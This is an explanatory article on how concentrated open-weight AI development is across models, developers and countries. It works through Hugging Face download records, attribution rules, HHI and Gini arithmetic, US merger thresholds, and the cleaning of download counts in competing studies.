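# Has open-weight AI development become more or less concentrated? Models, developers and countries compared

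## What are open-weight models, and what is in dispute about their concentration?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model acquires during training. A small model has a few million, and the largest have more than a trillion. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model, change it and share it without the developer's help, although the licence may forbid some of this. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, the company keeps the weights and customers send requests to its servers.

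A handful of companies control the leading closed models. Open-weight models could be a counterweight because thousands of people can publish and adapt them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which draws on five years of download records, warns that openness alone does not distribute power. A few models, firms or countries might still account for most of what people download and build on, even when anyone can take part. Researchers trying to measure this concentration have reached answers that seem incompatible.

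"Open-weight" is often used interchangeably with "open-source", but it is a weaker term. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks AI developers to share not only the weights but also the code and a sufficiently detailed account of the training data. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that people who have only the weights cannot fully audit or modify a system, and so inherit its developer's decisions. Few prominent developers meet the standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable releases and found none that came with the data recipe. One exception Mozilla cites is a Swiss public consortium, which released a national model with its data and training code. Most figures on concentration count any model with downloadable weights, whether or not it meets the open-source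 standard.

### From the developer to the user's computer

Training a large model from scratch means starting with random parameters and repeatedly adjusting them using an enormous body of text or images. This takes many specialised chips, and few organisations can afford it. Adapting an existing model is far cheaper. The original is called the base model, and any model made from its weights is called a derivative.

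Developers can make a derivative of an open-weight model in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, so that a general model gets better at, say, legal Spanish. A variant that takes less computation leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that modifies the model's behaviour when the two run together. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Quantization stores the same parameters at lower numerical precision so that they take up less memory.

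In one example from October 2026, an account called RecursiveSI published flint, a text model with 40 billion parameters. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model of this size takes up about 80 gigabytes, which is too much for any ordinary graphics card. Another account, Unsloth, then published a compressed edition. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face, describes Unsloth as "a community account publishing quantized and fine-tuning-ready builds".

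Compression of this kind typically works on small blocks of weights. The software stores a scaling factor for each block, then rounds each weight to the nearest of a few permitted levels. Four bits per weight allow sixteen levels and would shrink flint to a little over 20 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy. Unsloth saved its edition as GGUF, a file format for programs that run models on personal computers. A user can download Unsloth's file once and then run flint offline on a desktop machine. Neither RecursiveSI nor Unsloth learns how often, if ever, that person uses the model.

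Unsloth is in this case a repackager, an account that converts, compresses or re-uploads models trained by others. Hugging Face's public listing, *Models*, showed about 14,000 downloads for RecursiveSI's original in late October and about 178,000 for Unsloth's copy.

Both files are on the Hugging Face Model Hub, the main public site for sharing open-weight models, usually called "the Hub". According to Longpre and colleagues, it began in 2019 as a way to distribute two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. By late October 2026 it held 3,192,960 public models. The Hub counts each repository (a page with files on it) as a model, so flint and Unsloth's copy of flint count as two. The site also hosts about a million datasets and 1.5 million small applications, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet ifeng (凤凰网). Open-weight models are also shared elsewhere,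 but nearly all the evidence on concentration comes from the Hub's records.

The Hub belongs to one company, Hugging Face, which the chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy for $12.9 billion. Nvidia still aims to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Shares of Hub downloads do not measure this kind of concentration, because every download they count goes through the same site.

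### The competing accounts

Measurements of download share can differ widely, as the figures for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, show. Longpre and colleagues put Qwen at 4.6% of downloads in the year to August 2025, counting models of every kind created within that year. In *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers the leading open language models, Qwen accounts for 942 million of the 2.04 billion downloads tracked by March 2026, or about 46%. Neither figure is a mistake, and both are based on Hugging Face's download records.

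Four accounts of what has happened are in circulation.

One view is that development has spread to communities and individuals. In its spring review of the Hub, Hugging Face (2026) emphasizes the people and small groups who adapt and redistribute base models, and says it has never been easier for a single user to create a competitive model. These points are about who makes models. Hugging Face also calls the ecosystem "highly concentrated", but there it is referring to the large share of all downloads that goes to a few models.

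Longpre and colleagues report that American firms dominated the early years, that activity spread widely after image generators became popular in 2022, and that it began to consolidate again in 2025, this time around Chinese developers. They suspect a cycle in which a new technology spreads activity out and the leaders of the next wave then concentrate it again.

In Lambert and Brand's data, the lead passed from the French company Mistral to Meta, with its Llama models, and then to Alibaba, with Qwen. The field was never widely dispersed in between. Press coverage tends to describe a similar succession. Fortune (2026), for instance, reported in August that Alibaba had overtaken Meta and Google.

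The remaining account is that everyone still depends on the few firms that can train a base model, however many people publish derivatives. The Open Source Initiative similarly warns that decisions made upstream become defaults for everyone downstream. Longpre and colleagues cite Vipra and West for the view that the basic barrier is access to computing power. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn applies the argument to countries in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* ("Over the past seven months, American open-source models 'copied homework' from China"), reporting that American organisations release very large models, but often by adapting Chinese ones.

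These accounts contradict each other less than their tone suggests, because they are partly about different things. They cover releases (who publishes models, and how many), use (whose models people download, build on and run), and the ability to train a base model. Unsloth's copy of flint affected each of these differently. The upload added a release by somebody other than the original developer, which looks like less concentration. It also drew downloads to Unsloth, an account that already had a large following, which may well look like more concentration. It did not change the number of organisations able to train a model like flint.

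So thousands of new contributors can coexist with a handful of indispensable firms, and the first and last accounts may both be right. Longpre and colleagues' disagreement with Lambert and Brand is harder to resolve, because both groups are writing about use. Much of it comes from different choices about measurement.

### Four choices that decide the answer

Concentration is measured as shares of some quantity, and researchers must choose which quantity to use. Most studies use downloads, because the Hub records them for every model. Others count new derivatives, which show what people build on, or tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, as recorded by services that run models for customers. These measures can give very different results. A company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, while an automated test downloads the same small model every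 night and nobody reads the output. A large share of downloads also does not amount to power over anyone. The preprint of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre and colleagues, used the term "market power" freely. The version under review in 2026 uses "download-based usage share" instead, and cautions against reading the shares as commercial value or geopolitical strength.

Analysts also have to decide who gets credit for each download. Under uploader attribution, a download belongs to the account that published the file, so Unsloth gets the 178,000 downloads of its flint. Under base-model attribution, the analyst traces the file back through its listed parents to a model with no known parent, and credits that model's developer. The choice of rule can change which country gets the credit. In October 2026, a compressed version of a DeepSeek model had about 1.38 million downloads on the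 Hub, against 117,000 for the original edition. ISTA-DASLab, a research group in Austria, uploaded the compressed version, so its downloads count for Austria under uploader attribution and for China, where DeepSeek is based, under base-model attribution. Longpre and colleagues regard both rules as valid and use both. That seems right, as long as readers know which rule produced a given number, since uploader attribution measures who supplies usable files and base-model attribution measures whose training people rely on.

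The result in the Qwen example depends heavily on the market boundary, meaning the choice of which models to count. Longpre and colleagues include about 851,000 models that generate text, images, video or speech, or that sort and index documents. Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 prominent language models and leave out the rest because, they argue, small specialised models can dominate download numbers while having little effect on technological progress. Their approach is reasonable for studying who leads in language models but poorly suited to studying who takes part in open-weight development, because it excludes most of the participants. Hugging Face doubts that there is a single market and prefers to speak of overlapping sub-ecosystems.

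Nobody can show that the boundary explains the whole gap between 4.6% and 46%. The two studies also cover different periods, and Lambert and Brand's runs seven months later, through a stretch in which Qwen grew quickly. They also count repeated downloads differently. Because these differences occur together, their effects on the gap can't be cleanly separated.

The remaining issue is the level of aggregation, meaning whether shares are calculated for individual models, developers or countries. If ten firms based in one country each published ten models, and every model got the same number of downloads, each model would have 1% of the total, each firm 10% and the country 100%. A newspaper could accurately describe that field as wide open or as a national monopoly. If one of the firms then moved its headquarters abroad, concentration among countries would fall even though downloads had not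 changed.

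## How is concentration calculated, and why can models, developers and countries give different answers?

Every measure of concentration turns a list of shares that add up to 100% into a single number. Researchers who study open-weight models use several measures, which weigh large and small participants differently, so the same change can raise one and lower another.

### Four summaries of the same shares

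Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020), a short primer, gives the example of an industry in which one company has 50% of sales, three have 10% each and twenty have 1% each. The example works equally well if the 24 companies are models and the sales are downloads.

The simplest summary is the top-k share, the combined share of the k largest units. In this example the top-4 share is 50 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 80%, and the top-8 share is 84%. This measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the total is divided among the leaders. If the four largest models had 20% each, the top-4 share would still be 80%, with no single model in the lead.

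The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, uses the whole list. It is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For the 24 models, the HHI is 0.5² + 3 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.01² = 0.282. Squaring gives large shares much more weight, so the leader contributes almost nine-tenths of the index with half the downloads, and the twenty smallest models together contribute less than a hundredth with a fifth of the downloads. If the top four models had equal shares, the HHI would be only 0.162, but the top-4 share would still be 80%. Competition lawyers usually square percentages instead of fractions, which puts a monopoly at 100² = 10,000. Dividing by 10,000 gives the 0-to-1 scale used in *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

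The HHI is also the probability that two downloads picked at random (allowing for the same one twice) are of the same model. Ecologists apply the formula to species and call it Simpson's Diversity Index, as *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* explains.

An HHI of 0.282 is easier to interpret as an effective number of equal-sized units, which is 1/HHI. The Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000) describes ten widget makers with a 10% share each. Their HHI is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, so the effective number is 1/0.10 = 10. For the 24 models it is 1/0.282, or about 3.5, so one model with a large share and 23 with smaller shares are about as concentrated as three or four models with equal shares.

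The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, compares the actual shares with perfectly equal ones. To calculate it, an analyst ranks the models from least to most downloaded and multiplies each share by its rank:

G = 2(1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + n·sₙ)/n − (n + 1)/n

In the example, the twenty smallest models contribute 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2.1 to the bracket, the next three contribute 0.1 × (21 + 22 + 23) = 6.6, and the leader contributes 0.5 × 24 = 12. The total is 20.7, so G = 2 × 20.7/24 − 25/24, or about 0.68. If all 24 models had equal shares, G would be 0. According to Conversable Economist, people have sometimes called the HHI a Gini index, which is unfortunate because the two can behave very differently.

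Suppose that developers upload another 5,000 models and nobody downloads them. The top-4 share stays at 80% and the HHI at 0.282, because models with no downloads add nothing to either. The Gini coefficient, however, rises from 0.68 to 0.998. Adding unused models multiplies the gap between the Gini coefficient and 1 by the old number of models divided by the new number, so the gap falls from 0.317 to 0.317 × 24/5,024, or 0.0015. If the new models instead take 1% of downloads between them, the HHI falls to 0.276, indicating slightly less concentration, while the Gini coefficient still rises to about 0.99, indicating far more.

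Whether to count rarely downloaded models matters on the Hub, where uploading a model costs almost nothing. Longpre and colleagues leave out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which removes more than half of the 1.88 million models then on the Hub but only 2.4% of downloads. Putting them back would lower an HHI based on all downloads by about 5% (0.976² is 0.953), but it would more than double the number of models that enter the Gini coefficient, most of them with hardly any users.

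A high Gini coefficient on the Hub is therefore weak evidence that people depend on a few models. It does show how unlikely a typical uploader is to find an audience. The HHI and the top-k share are more useful for measuring dependence.

The HHI has a complication of its own, which is that it responds to the number of units as well as to inequality among them. For n units,

HHI = 1/n + n × (variance of the shares)

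When all shares are equal, the variance is zero and the HHI is 1/n. Ten models with equal shares therefore have a higher HHI than a hundred, although the Gini coefficient is 0 in both cases. Adding unused models to the list doesn't change the HHI, because 1/n falls and the variance term rises by the same amount.

### From models to developers to countries

To calculate the HHI by country instead of by developer, an analyst adds together the shares of developers in the same country before squaring them. This raises the HHI.

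Let S_g be the share of all downloads that goes to country g. The country-level HHI is the sum of these squared shares:

country HHI = Σ S_g²

Now take a developer in country g that accounts for a fraction w of that country's downloads. Its share of all downloads is S_g × w, and the square of that is S_g² × w². Adding up w² over all the developers in the country gives h_g, the HHI that the country would have if nothing outside it existed. The country's developers therefore contribute S_g² × h_g between them, and adding up the countries gives

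developer HHI = Σ S_g² × h_g

Since h_g is an HHI, it can't be more than 1, and it equals 1 only if a single developer has all of the country's downloads. The developer HHI can therefore never be higher than the country HHI. The probability reading gives the same result, because two downloads from the same developer must also come from the same country, but two from the same country may come from different developers.

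The same identity links models to developers if S_g is a developer's share and h_g is the HHI among its own models. When every model belongs to exactly one developer and every developer to exactly one country, the HHI cannot fall from models to developers or from developers to countries.

The leaderboards in *Economies of Open Intelligence* list the ten largest models, developers and countries by share of downloads in the year to August 2025. Squaring the ten listed shares and adding the results gives a minimum for each HHI. We can also calculate a maximum, because nothing outside the top ten can have a share larger than the tenth-largest. The HHI is between 0.002 and 0.009 for models, between 0.046 and 0.057 for developers, and about 0.23 for countries. The same downloads are therefore as concentrated as if they were split equally among more than a hundred models, about twenty developers,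 or four to five countries.

Any set of downloads would produce this ordering, even one in which countries played no role, so it is not a finding about AI. Comparing concentration at a single level over time, or with other fields at the same level, is more informative.

The identity only holds if both levels use the same downloads and the same rule for crediting them. Each developer must also be assigned to a country, and many on the Hub aren't. Longpre and colleagues assign no country to unaffiliated users, and their national ranking puts them all in a single category with 33.8% of downloads. Counted as a country, that category contributes 0.338², or 0.114, which is half of the national HHI of 0.23. Counting its members as separate individuals would cut the HHI roughly in half. Leaving them out and rescaling the other shares would raise it to about 0.26. None of these options is obviously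 right, since nobody outside Hugging Face can tell how many of these users live in the same country.

The Gini coefficient follows no such rule across levels. If three countries had equal shares and each contained one giant developer and a thousand tiny ones, the Gini coefficient would be 0 for countries and close to 1 for developers. Its maximum for n units is also (n − 1)/n, so with three countries it can't go above 0.67. This makes Gini coefficients for models and countries hardly comparable.

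### How the levels can move in opposite directions

The fixed order does not show whether concentration is rising or falling. In a hypothetical world with three countries, country A has two firms in year 1, one with 40% of downloads and one with 20%. Countries B and C have one firm each, with 20% apiece. Every firm's downloads are spread evenly over ten models. By year 2, A has eight firms, while B and C still have one each. Each of these ten firms has 10% of downloads and only one model.

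| Level | Largest share, year 1 → year 2 | HHI, year 1 → year 2 | Effective number, year 1 → year 2 | Gini, year 1 → year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4% → 10% | 0.028 → 0.10 | 36 → 10 | 0.15 → 0 |
| Developers | 40% → 10% | 0.28 → 0.10 | 3.6 → 10 | 0.15 → 0 |
| Countries | 60% → 80% | 0.44 → 0.66 | 2.3 → 1.5 | 0.27 → 0.47 |

By the HHI, concentration rose among models and countries but fell among developers. The identity shows where the changes came from. In year 1, A has 60% of downloads, split two to one between its two firms, so its internal index is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.56. A's firms contribute 0.6² × 0.56 = 0.20 to the developer HHI. B and C contribute 0.04 each, so the developer HHI is 0.28.

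In year 2, A's share has grown to 80%, but eight firms now split it equally, so A's internal index has dropped to 1/8. A's contribution is 0.8² × 1/8 = 0.08, and B and C add 0.01 each. The country's share grew while its largest firm lost most of its lead, and the second change had the larger effect.

The model figures depend on how many models each firm publishes. In year 1, each firm has ten equally popular models, so the model HHI is a tenth of the developer HHI. In year 2, each firm has one model, so the two are identical. The model HHI therefore more than tripled even though downloads became more evenly spread over firms. The Gini coefficient for models fell to 0 because the ten remaining models are equally popular. The two measures point in opposite directions, so the answer for models depends on whether a loss of variety counts as concentration. It probably should for someone worried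 that a flaw in one model could affect many users.

In year 2, a customer worried about depending on a single company would be better off, but a government worried about depending on country A would be worse off. The customer would learn more from an index of concentration by developer, and the government from one by country.

Longpre and colleagues find that concentration fell and then rose again in 2025 at all three levels. Because the levels can diverge, this shared pattern is an empirical finding rather than a consequence of how concentration is calculated.

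### Checking a published figure

Readers can also use the identity to find errors. In a sentence about the years before late 2022, both the preprint and the revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* describe HHI "at the national and developer level" as "beginning around 0.3 and 0.6 in 2021". Read in that order, the figures are 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, which is impossible if both cover the same downloads under the same crediting rule.

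The shares that Longpre and colleagues report for the period show that 0.6 cannot be the developer HHI. An HHI cannot exceed the largest share, because it is an average of the shares, with each share weighted by its own size. A developer HHI of 0.6 would therefore require one developer to have at least 60% of downloads, but Google, Meta and OpenAI, the three largest American organisations, had between 40% and 60% together. Even if one of them had held nearly all of the 60% and every other developer had been tiny, the developer HHI would have been only about 0.6² = 0.36.

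The national figure can't be 0.3, because the United States had more than 60% of downloads and so contributed more than 0.36 (0.6 squared) on its own. The sentence should give about 0.6 for countries and about 0.3 for developers.

Dividing the developer HHI by the country HHI gives an average of the countries' internal indices h_g, weighted by the squares of their shares. For 2021 this is roughly 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, based on rounded inputs, which is the value for a country with two equal developers. Because of the weights, the ratio mostly reflects concentration within the United States, where a few organisations accounted for much of the country's dominance at the time. In the three-country example, the ratio drops from 0.64 to 0.15 because A's lead in year 2 no longer depends on one or two firms.

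### What competition authorities use the HHI for

American competition authorities use the HHI to decide which mergers to treat with suspicion. In *Guideline 1* of their December 2023 merger guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, or 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale. A market with five equal firms would be above this threshold, at 0.20, and one with six would be below it, at 0.167.

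A high HHI isn't illegal in itself. The agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 0.01 and leaves either the market's HHI above 0.18 or the merged firm with more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut this presumption with other evidence.

If firms with shares a and b merge, (a + b)² replaces a² + b² in the HHI, which rises by 2ab. For firms with shares of 20% and 5%, the increase is 2 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.02, twice what the guidelines treat as significant.

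The 0.18 threshold dates from 1982. The agencies raised it in 2010 and restored it in 2023, arguing that it better reflected the law and the risk to competition. After the change of administration, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson kept the 2023 guidelines in force, partly because rewriting them would be slow and expensive, and the Department of Justice said it would use them "until further notice". Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, confirmed in July that they still shape how the agencies review mergers.

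The Cournot model, in which firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce, gives some theoretical support for using squared shares. In this model, a firm's profit margin, as a fraction of the price, equals its market share divided by the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%). The average margin, weighted by market share, is therefore HHI/elasticity. With an HHI of 0.28 and an elasticity of 2, it would be 14% of the price. Developers of open-weight models mostly charge nothing for downloads, so the formula has no margin to predict.

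The agencies also have to define a market before they can calculate anyone's share of it. The Department of Justice's *Market Definition* describes a common method, the hypothetical monopolist test. The test is whether a single firm that controlled a group of products could profitably make terms worse for customers, often by raising a price by 5%. If too many customers would switch to something outside the group, the group is too narrow to be a market. A 5% increase doesn't change the price of a free product, but worse terms can also mean lower quality, fewer features or less innovation.

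All the models on the Hub would make an odd market by this standard, because someone who needs to transcribe speech can't switch to a video generator. The agencies do sometimes group products that aren't substitutes, such as a hospital's various treatments, but only when the conditions of competition are similar for each. It would take evidence to show this for speech recognition and image generation. A narrower group, such as language models that can run on a laptop, seems more promising, although its users might still see closed models as an alternative.

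Downloads could in principle measure market share. According to the Department of Justice's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration*, the number of users or the frequency of use may be informative where price plays little part. The choice of market would still strongly affect the HHI, because the index squares each share. Qwen's 46% share in Lambert and Brand's sample of language models would add 0.21 to the HHI, which alone exceeds the 0.18 threshold. Its 4.6% share in the broader data of Longpre and colleagues would add 0.002, a hundredth as much.

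Applying the threshold to countries makes even less sense. Countries don't set prices or publish models, and firms based in the same country may compete with each other. A country HHI treats each country's firms as if they had merged. In year 1 of the example, merging country A's two firms would raise the developer HHI by 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16, from 0.28 to 0.44, which is the country HHI. Any comparison of five or fewer countries would also count as highly concentrated, because the HHI of five or fewer units is at least 0.20.

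The model HHI can instead understate concentration among developers, because one firm can own many models. In year 1 it is 0.028, far below the threshold, although one firm has 40% of all downloads. If A's two firms merged and kept their twenty models, the developer HHI would rise, but the model HHI would stay at 0.028 and the country HHI at 0.44.

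## What does a download count, and how is the record cleaned?

The accuracy of any concentration index for open-weight models depends on the accuracy of the download counts behind it. The Hub counts requests for files, and many of these come from automated software. Longpre and colleagues remove much of this traffic before calculating shares. Lambert and Brand remove little of it, but they limit their study to prominent language models.

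### What the Hub records

A model's repository may hold dozens of files, because developers split large models into pieces and offer them in several formats. To avoid counting every file, the Hub counts only requests for certain "query files", according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. The default is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's structure. A program that fetches only this file adds to the download count without downloading the weights.

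The Hub counts both GET requests, which retrieve a file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only details such as its size or version. Programs often send HEAD requests to check whether a saved copy is up to date, so the download count can rise when someone starts a model already stored on their own machine.

For GGUF, the format Unsloth used for flint, the Hub instead counts every file downloaded, because each one normally works on its own. Someone who downloads a whole repository with ten GGUF files adds ten to the count, although Hugging Face expects most people to take a single file.

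The public counter also includes repeat requests. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, a guide for organisations that publish on the Hub, says that the ordinary figures do not exclude repeat downloads by the same user. A company's automated test that fetches a model every half hour would add 1,440 downloads in 30 days, while a person who downloads the model once and uses it offline all month would add one.

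Friedman (2026), in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, counted 2.81 billion downloads of the top 3,000 models in the 30 days before 9 July 2026. The most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that they are easier to search. It had 255 million downloads, or about 100 every second. Some counts look like errors. On the page of one audio model, a user called llama-anon asked whether 758 million downloads in a month meant the counter was faulty.

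Automated traffic goes disproportionately to small models, so it inflates their share of downloads as well as the total. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly because automated tests load it more often. Some of that gap is real demand, since far more people own a computer that can run the small model.

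### One download per user per day

*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses weekly download figures from Hugging Face's internal logs, covering June 2020 to August 2025. The public site shows only a 30-day count and an all-time total for each model. Four of the paper's nine authors work at Hugging Face.

This dataset counts at most one download per user per model per day. The half-hourly test therefore drops from 1,440 downloads a month to 30, which is still 30 times the count for someone who downloads the model once. Longpre and colleagues keep repeat downloads on different days because these are often the strongest available sign that someone is still using a model, but a test that runs every day produces the same sign.

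A "user" may not be one person. Hugging Face's request logs for publishers identify signed-in users by account and everyone else by IP address, with both scrambled for privacy. If Hugging Face's internal rule for counting users works the same way, signed-out staff who share an office IP address count as one user, and a test that runs on a new cloud machine each time may count as many.

Deduplication makes the download record much smaller. Longpre and colleagues analyse 2.2 billion deduplicated downloads over five years, but their introduction gives the Hub 1.7 billion "unique, cumulative downloads", so the total is best treated as approximate. By March 2025, the public all-time counter for a single model had reached 2.17 billion, according to the dataset released with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025). *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging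 Face* (2025) gives 36.45 billion downloads for 50 accounts by October of that year, more than sixteen times the deduplicated total for the whole Hub.

The team then removes models below the 200-download minimum, which leaves 851,000. The minimum applies to a model's lifetime downloads, so a model uploaded in July 2025 had only a few weeks to reach it. But the effect on shares can't be large, because the excluded models had few downloads in total.

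Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models appeared in more than one week, so the sample contains 2,875 distinct models, which account for 49.6% of all downloads. Four annotators recorded how each model was trained, what it descended from and whether its training data were available. An expert reviewed about a tenth of the labels and found that at least 90% were correct in every category. The family tree of models covers only this sample, which limits what anyone can say about the origins of the other half of downloads.

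The study also has a public dashboard, which uses the public counts without deduplication. Its results can differ substantially from the paper's, though Longpre and colleagues call them only "slightly different". The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* attributed 44.2% of downloads of popular new models to China and 27.9% to the United States, whereas the paper gives 17.1% and 15.8% for the year to August 2025. The Decoder's figures imply a total of about 6.1 billion downloads, nearly three times what the paper counts over five years, so they probably come from the dashboard. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), who name the dashboard as their source, also found a Chinese share of more than 45% among the most popular recent models. Repeat requests may not explain the whole gap, because the dashboard could also credit adapted models differently. The 44% and the 17% both circulate as findings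 of the same study, but they come from different counts.

### The one-year window

Even after deduplication, a test that runs daily can keep adding downloads for years. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta released in 2022. Automated tests of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, download OPT-125M even though hardly anyone uses the model for anything else.

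Longpre and colleagues therefore count a download only if the model is less than a year old, a rule they call the Rolling Window Filter. Downloads of OPT-125M stopped counting in 2023, and none of the 255 million monthly downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, from 2021, would count. They reason that better or more efficient models usually appear within a year, and that after this point automated traffic increasingly obscures real choices.

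The window also removes real use. A company may have built its search engine on a model from 2021 and kept it because replacing it would mean reprocessing every document. The filtered data leave out this strong form of dependence, so the filtered shares are better evidence of what people are newly adopting than of everything they rely on.

Another problem is that a model's age is measured from the creation of its repository, which may be long after the model was trained. In the ranking for the year to August 2025, the second most popular model is stable-diffusion-v1-5, an image generator released in October 2022, with 2.4% of downloads. Its original publisher, Runway, deleted the repository in August 2024, and copies uploaded by other people count as new models. An archived copy has another 1.1%, and a converted edition of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 0.8%. So at least 4.3% of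 the downloads in a ranking of new models went to models released in 2022 or earlier. This method can exclude an original developer's downloads while counting those of someone who uploads the same model later.

The ranking is also stricter than the charts that follow shares over time, because it includes only models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Meta's Llama 3, from April 2024, counts in the charts until April 2025 but not in the ranking. The ranking also leaves out every Qwen model released before August 2024, so Qwen's 4.6% covers only its newer models. The models in the ranking had different amounts of time to collect downloads, from eleven months for one created in September 2024 to a few weeks for one created in July 2025.

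In the revised version of the paper, which is under review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Longpre and colleagues repeat the analysis with no age limit and with a six-month limit. Without a limit, BERT, CLIP and other early models keep a noticeable share of downloads in later years. With a six-month limit, concentration falls and then rises again in 2025, as in the main analysis, but more sharply. The team chose one year as a compromise that keeps sustained adoption while removing much of the stale downloads.

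This suggests that the exact length of the window matters little, but it is less reassuring about using a window at all. The team write in their main text that the overall pattern holds in both tests, but in the caption to the concentration charts they claim the 2025 increase only for the one-year and six-month limits. It is therefore unclear how strongly concentration rose in 2025 if old models count. The team also chart this comparison only for developers and countries, not for single models, where one popular old model could have a large effect.

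### A shorter list of language models

Lambert and Brand published *The ATOM Report* in April 2026 and revised it in May. They selected models by hand and tracked their downloads from November 2023 to March 2026. They excluded embedding models, such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and editions packaged for personal computers, so Unsloth's copy of flint would not qualify.

| | *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Lambert and Brand |
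|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2020 to August 2025 | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Models | 851,000 of all kinds | About 1,500 language models |
| Repeat downloads | One per user, model and day | All counted file requests |
| Models over a year old | Excluded from the main analysis | Included |
| Editions for personal computers | Included | Excluded |
| Total downloads | 2.2 billion | 2.04 billion |

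The totals are similar by coincidence, since the two studies count very different things. Lambert and Brand count file requests, so the half-hourly test would add all 1,440 of its monthly downloads. They filter outliers only in the early part of the data, so later bursts of automated traffic remain in their totals.

Their main protection against distortion is the list itself, but it still includes small language models, which need little compute to run and are often used in automated tests. The most-downloaded model in their size rankings is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 150.6 million downloads. Downloads are counted as file requests, so nobody can tell from the count how many came from people who had chosen to use Qwen.

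The list has also changed over time. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* used an earlier round of the same data and covered 1,152 models. Lambert and Brand extended their data collection to every organisation only in July 2025, so the earlier data may miss some smaller developers. A change in Qwen's share between editions could partly reflect a change in the list.

To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand propose a Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM. They sort models into seven size groups and calculate

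RAM = model's downloads after t days / median downloads after t days of the ten most-downloaded models in its size group

A RAM score of 1 means a model is keeping pace with the typical leading model of its size. Thirty days after release, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 2.7 million downloads and Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million. Their RAM scores were 14.5 and 3.3, because downloads on that scale are much rarer for a model with 120 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. RAM scores are a sensible way to judge a new release, but they don't correct the shares, because they are ratios within size groups and don't add up to a total.

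Lambert and Brand estimate new downloads from changes in the Hub's all-time totals, which only works if the totals never fall. In June 2026, a developer reported on Hugging Face's forum that the totals for several models had fallen (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, 2026). The count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had dropped from 6.69 million to 6.00 million in five days, and the count for Qwen3.5-4B had dropped by 8.6%. A Hugging Face employee replied that the team knew about the issue and was working on it. The developer's report came after the period that Lambert and Brand cover, but another participant pointed to an earlier bug, acknowledged in June 2025, that had affected updates to the all-time totals.

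In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand give both "over 3 billion" and 2.04 billion downloads for their study period, possibly also because they used different counts. They credit Meta with 476 million downloads in total, but the 17 Llama models in their lists of the most-downloaded models add up to about 509 million, so the lists must use a broader count than Meta's total does. The lists may use the Hub's all-time counters, which would include downloads of Llama 2 before November 2023 and any outliers that Lambert and Brand removed elsewhere. The 3 billion could be a sum of the same kind, though this is only a guess.

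Qwen's 46% share is based on a total of 2.04 billion downloads and would fall to 31% if the total were 3 billion. If the larger total comes from a broader count, 31% is too low, because Qwen's count would rise as well. The 46% figure is safer, as long as Qwen's count and the 2.04 billion come from the same series.

Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*, from the same group, announced a public dashboard in August 2026, with daily updates on downloads and derivatives by organisation and region. These figures are more current, but daily updates don't help separate downloads by people from downloads by automated tests.

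### Use that leaves no record on the Hub

These filters deal with downloads that reflect little use, but none of them accounts for a single download that leads to a lot of use. A cloud company, for instance, can store its own copy of a model and offer it to thousands of customers, whose use never shows up on the Hub. This probably matters most for the largest models, which few people can run at home, so download shares are likely to understate their use.

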